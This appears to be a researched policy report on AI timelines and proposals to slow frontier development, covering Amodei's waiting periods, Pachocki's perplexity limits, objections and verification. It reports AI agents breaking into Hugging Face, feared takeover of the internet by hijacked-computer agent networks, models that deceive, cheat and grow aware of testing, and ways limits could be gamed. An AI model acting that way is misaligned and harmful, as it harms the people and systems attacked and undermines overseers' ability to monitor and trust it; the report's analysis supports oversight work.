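A change in forecasts can affect a researcher and a funder differently, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the future is worth 1 in the short scenario and 1.4 in the medium one. The researcher can reduce risk by 2 points in the short scenario and 1 point in the medium one, while the funder can reduce it by 0.5 points in the short scenario and 1 point in the medium one. An early crossing raises the probability of the short scenario from 15 to 40 percent and lowers that of the medium one from 45 to 35 percent, with the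 rest on longer timelines.

| Person | Scenario | Leverage | Priority before the crossing | Priority after the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Short | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Researcher | Medium | 1.4 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Funder | Short | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Funder | Medium | 1.4 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The researcher should switch to the short scenario, while the funder should still prioritize the medium one. The funder would also switch if it found projects that could use money well within a year, so it is worth looking for them before deciding.

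The estimate of 30 to 50 percent deserves little weight. Each contributor multiplied four probabilities: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, leaving people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or cooperation. Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the last two probabilities, which the note describes as "illegible guesses". If they were equal in both scenarios, the advantage would shrink to between 4 and 6 percent. The comparison with 2045 also appears to contain an error, because Mia's four figures multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 given in the note.

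Forethought says the contributors might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. Their estimates also depend on a contested view of world politics, in which China is more likely to lead if AI comes later, and extreme concentration of power is more likely if China leads. The calculation counts only the chance of a nearly ideal long-term future. Someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today could reasonably give the second factor much less weight and concentrate on where they can reduce the risk most.

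The distinction between probability and leverage is useful even without these numbers. News of faster progress raises the probability of short timelines, but it doesn't show that another grant would do much good if timelines are short. It may even lower leverage, because less time remains to act. Forethought thinks timelines of ten years or more probably offer the most leverage for people working on the quality of the future after AI arrives, rather than on preventing a takeover.

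Forethought's *Broad Timelines* mainly argues that most people should stop trying to decide whether short or long timelines are correct. When experts disagree this much, a funder has good reason to support several kinds of work. Individual researchers can still specialise, since one person can rarely do every kind well.

### What does overreacting cost?

If the early crossing was a measurement error or progress slows again, some of the response will have been a mistake. Warnings that don't come true make the next warning less credible. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) says this happened with biological weapons. Advocates used the threat to make AI risk vivid to politicians, and some politicians concluded that the threat was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that the current danger was limited, the advocates lost credibility.

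The public may ignore careful wording too. Leicht notes that policy groups usually explained that any one disaster was unlikely, but politicians and the media remembered the worst scenarios. A warning should therefore give a probability, a date and the evidence that would lower the estimate.

Pushing for rules early can also strengthen opposition to later ones. The fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, left behind a coalition of critics who had already worked out which arguments succeeded. Companies feel the costs of a safety rule immediately, while the public may never notice a disaster it prevented. Leicht would have put more effort into government testing institutes, which gained expertise and met less resistance. He concedes that his case for waiting is weaker if AI advances in sudden jumps without smaller accidents first. Faster progress driven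 by AI makes such jumps more plausible, so his advice to build institutions is stronger than his advice to delay rules.

The losses from abandoning long-term work are harder to see. Forethought gives examples of projects that may take a decade to pay off, such as reaching students, supporting politicians early in their careers and helping an AI safety field grow in China. If funders stop them after a false alarm, staff leave and partners lose trust, so restarting takes longer than the interruption lasted. If rebuilding a project would cost three times what ending it saves, ending it makes sense only if the chance of needing it again is below one in three. A small continuing grant may therefore be better than closing the project.

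Rules written for a false alarm can last for years. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also note that SB 1047 would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built the base of a leading reasoning model with a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition much faster than lawmakers.

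Waiting too long can produce bad rules as well. IFP fears that a frightened public will demand broad bans on new data centres, which would also deprive defenders of computing power. Fourteen American states are already considering statewide moratoriums. A government with a prepared plan is less likely to adopt whatever proposal is popular after an accident.

Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a regulator with more staff and powers might use them too readily. They want elected officials to oversee it, but those officials could be under the same public pressure to act. An automatic end date would add some protection. Reporting and testing duties could expire after a year unless lawmakers renewed them. Security rules would need to last longer, because a company has little reason to rebuild its data centres for a rule that may expire before the work is finished.

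## Should an early crossing lead to a slower pace of AI development?

When a threshold is crossed early, governments and companies can try to prepare faster, or slow AI development to give their preparations time to catch up. After METR reported in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, several prominent forecasters and company leaders argued for slowing down. Their proposals range from a complete pause to a short wait before a company may use each new model to help build the next one. President Trump and many smaller AI companies oppose a slowdown.

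### The case for a pause

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who now expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, say it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced models. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, they say they would ideally want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Lifland fears that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants a pause until security and alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) are much better.

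The argument for slowing down depends mainly on lead times. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a safeguard started in November 2026 would probably not be ready before 2029. Money can speed up some of this preparation, but probably not all of it. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the safeguards that money can't speed up enough will be ready in time only if the capability is delayed. The AI Futures Project also expects that once AI does all the research, each generation of systems will probably be more misaligned than the one before, so problems missed at the start could get worse.

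Two of the group's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue against letting regulators approve models one at a time instead. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they think nobody can reliably predict what dangers a model may pose, so official approval could make a dangerous model look safe.

A pause also needs a condition for ending it, and "much better shape" is hard to measure. Without a more specific condition, people who want to resume work and people who don't could argue about it indefinitely.

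### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI progress without stopping it. One reason he gives is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other is his alarm at the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

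Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how to build safer ones. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

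His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law to support this plan. Its most specific proposal is a waiting period before a new model may help develop its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the wait to last 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend it. Anthropic has already introduced a 14-day wait for newly trained models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety work.

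The wait limits how many generations of models can build on one another. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait 6, and a 90-day wait 4. This limit would help prevent runaway progress, but researchers could keep using older models while they waited. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from today's pace. He is probably right about the waiting period, but Amodei also wants companies to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing further, which could slow them much more, depending on where the law set those thresholds.

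Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be safe or how Anthropic would discover that it can't. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, his main disagreement with Christiano is about whether others would take part.

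### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits on the models themselves. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. For example, they might first need a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. They would then set further limits, each with its own condition.

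The limits would use perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. Testers record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and then calculate:

Log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

Perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 80, 50, 40 and 25 percent. Its log-perplexity is 0.80 and its perplexity is about 2.2, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions, so giving the last token 40 percent instead of 25 would have improved its log-perplexity to 0.69.

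OpenAI tests its models on part of its own internal code. The table shows the scores in Pachocki's essay and converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
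| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be. The range is only an extrapolation (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026), and he has not proposed it as the limit. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not give a first limit or a date for one.

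### What the limit would catch, miss and reward

A perplexity limit would catch a better base model (the model as it is after pre-training) whether the improvement came from more computing power or better methods. A compute threshold misses improvements from better methods, and much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute, as a METR researcher known as Tenobrus argues in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A perplexity limit can also apply before anyone knows which new abilities a model has, so it doesn't depend on testers thinking of every danger.

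But it would miss most of what happens after pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 can do far more. Most of that progress came from later training and the move to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go only slightly beyond GPT-4's score, they could probably still have built GPT-5.2.

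Companies close to the limit would therefore have a reason to shift their effort to later training and to running more agents. They would also have a reason to make their base models look worse by having them score higher on perplexity, which developers normally try to minimize. A company could do this by leaving out training text that resembled the test and teaching the model that material later. To make this harder, the agreement would need several secret test sets, rules about later training, and separate tests of dangerous abilities.

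Comparing companies is also difficult. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it had OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte for companies with different tokenizers:

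Bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

One model might have a log-perplexity of 0.8 with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another 0.6 with tokens that average 3 bytes. Both score about 0.29 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well.

Some of the text is impossible to predict, so no model can score zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach that score, smaller drops in perplexity will mean larger gains in intelligence. Developers would then need to set later limits closer together, but they wouldn't know how close.

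Despite these problems, perplexity is worth publishing, because it would at least let outsiders see whether one company's base models were improving faster than before. It isn't ready to serve as a limit by itself.

### The case against slowing

Trump objects to a slowdown, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of its rivals. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has also objected to a slowdown, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg considers an industry-wide one unnecessary.

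Smaller companies fear that a freeze would protect the leaders. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that in an industry-wide freeze, the company with the strongest model would dominate the market. This is a good argument against freezing every company at its current level, but a much weaker one against a common capability limit, because Bellamy's institute could keep improving until it reached the same limit as the leaders.

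Rules that are expensive to follow could still favour large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules designed for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An agency that can extend a waiting period has power over companies, so a law would need to state the grounds for an extension and let companies appeal.

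A slowdown would also delay any benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths, and supporters of a slowdown have to argue that the reduction in risk outweighs those deaths.

Defenders may need better AI too. In a September essay quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), Pachocki called this the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. But he said the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. Companies can give defenders more access to existing models while delaying new ones, though this would no longer be enough if attackers obtained something better.

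Musk has suggested a different compromise. He thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse but do little about the danger that worries Kokotajlo and Lifland most, because AI would still speed up research inside the companies.

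### Is the acceleration real?

The case for slowing down now is much weaker if METR's result is specific to Anthropic or to the tests METR used. OpenAI's perplexity scores help check this because they come from another company and a different kind of measurement, and they show a steep acceleration in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it has little test data.

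Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. OpenAI's data therefore support the claim that AI is improving faster but do little to show that AI is causing it. The cause matters for policy because progress from spending should slow when spending does, while progress from AI's own research could keep accelerating. However, Pachocki reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and thinks it could produce many major advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

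Anthropic could help settle this by publishing perplexity scores for its own models, as Mowshowitz has asked. A similar bend in those scores would strengthen the case for a general acceleration. If there is no such bend, METR's result might come from better post-training or from a flaw in the benchmark index. Anthropic may have legal reasons to wait, since it is in a quiet period until 14 December after recently selling shares to the public.

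### Would rivals follow?

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's SpaceXAI all say they support slowing down, according to WKAR, but they disagree on how. Their actions are a better guide to whether they will. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Even Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its call to pace frontier AI development does not describe its own development or release schedule.

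Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This limits how much time a company or country can gain by slowing down alone. If the leader is 12 months from a dangerous capability and halves its pace, it will need 24 months. A rival that is 6 months behind and keeps its old pace will get there in 18 months, so the slowdown delays the capability by only 6 months and the rival takes the lead. If the rival starts 12 months behind, both get there in 24 months and the delay is 12 months.

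In this example, the leader can't gain more time than its lead, so the year or two Amodei wants would probably require China to slow down too, by agreement or because of outside restrictions. A rival that depends on copying the leader would also slow somewhat if the leader did. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up.

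The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures to stop companies from training models on the outputs of American models without permission. These measures could preserve the American lead, but they also make Chinese cooperation harder to get. According to Alberto, China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

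American companies also face a legal obstacle. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would delay improvements to paid subscriptions. Even if the case fails, companies have good reason to want a law permitting such an agreement before they make one.

### Can outsiders check?

Evaluators inside a company can inspect training records and check whether a new model is helping with research before its waiting period ends. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them. But Mowshowitz says evaluators have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

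Even with good access, evaluators may be unable to tell the public what they found, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows. A slowdown agreement would work better if evaluators could confidentially give a regulator all relevant findings. They would also need to publish a plain verdict on whether the company had kept to the agreement.

Checking another country's compliance would be much harder. The available methods are immature, as IFP found, and foreign evaluators would have even more trouble getting access to company secrets. A ban on very large training runs would probably be easier to check than a perplexity limit, because such runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, whereas inspectors would need the model itself to measure perplexity. For an agreement with China, it may be better to choose a limit that inspectors can check, even if it is less precise.

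### What would the extra time be for?

A slowdown reduces risk only if people use the time to solve problems that would otherwise remain. The Indian Express lists Amodei's priorities as more careful operations, alignment, research into what happens inside models, and more time for testing. Pachocki's proposal has an advantage over a fixed delay because developers would have to reach a specific milestone before continuing, whereas a company could wait out a fixed delay without solving anything.

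Pachocki doubts that safety research can keep up by itself. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to make it safe to speed up pre-training as much as possible. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well and models to become more aware of being tested. If he is right, waiting until after the next jump in capability would make safety work more difficult.

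Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training its next frontier model is already a small trial of this idea, though an extra year would take almost nine such delays. The company wants to use the time to improve the model's security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The trial would be much more informative if Anthropic published its goals for the six weeks and how much of the work it finished.

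### Steps taken by December 2026

Governments and companies have taken several steps since September, but none of them sets a binding limit on the pace of AI development.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Bill |
| September | White House steps towards an incident hotline with China and further cooperation | Diplomatic arrangement |
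| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Trump and six company leaders | Voluntary |
| October | Industry draft of a federal AI law | Draft |
| 22 November | Pachocki's common limits | Proposal without a number or date |
| 30 November | Anthropic's announcement of delayed training, a 14-day wait and a halt to general releases of new frontier models | Company decisions |

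The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the accord emphasises self-regulation and sets up four layers of oversight, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Altman wants to use the companies' promise to develop safety standards to open a discussion of perplexity. The accord could therefore lead to common limits, but it sets no legal penalty for a company that refuses them.

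The hotline would let the American and Chinese governments warn each other about AI incidents without requiring either country to slow down. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and officials who already talk regularly would find it easier to negotiate limits later.

Congress has very different proposals before it. The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The industry's October draft would override some state AI laws and restrict the government's power to block a dangerous model unless the model posed a risk of imminent catastrophic harm. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, and The Business Times reports that some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. However, Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

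Anthropic's lobbying will show how much support Amodei's plan has inside his company. Amodei promises in his essay to make a law based on his five principles one of his top priorities, with states largely free to adopt stronger protections. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the essay in a public post that Common Dreams quotes, but objected that Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill, the October draft. Bullock wants lawmakers to write the bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.
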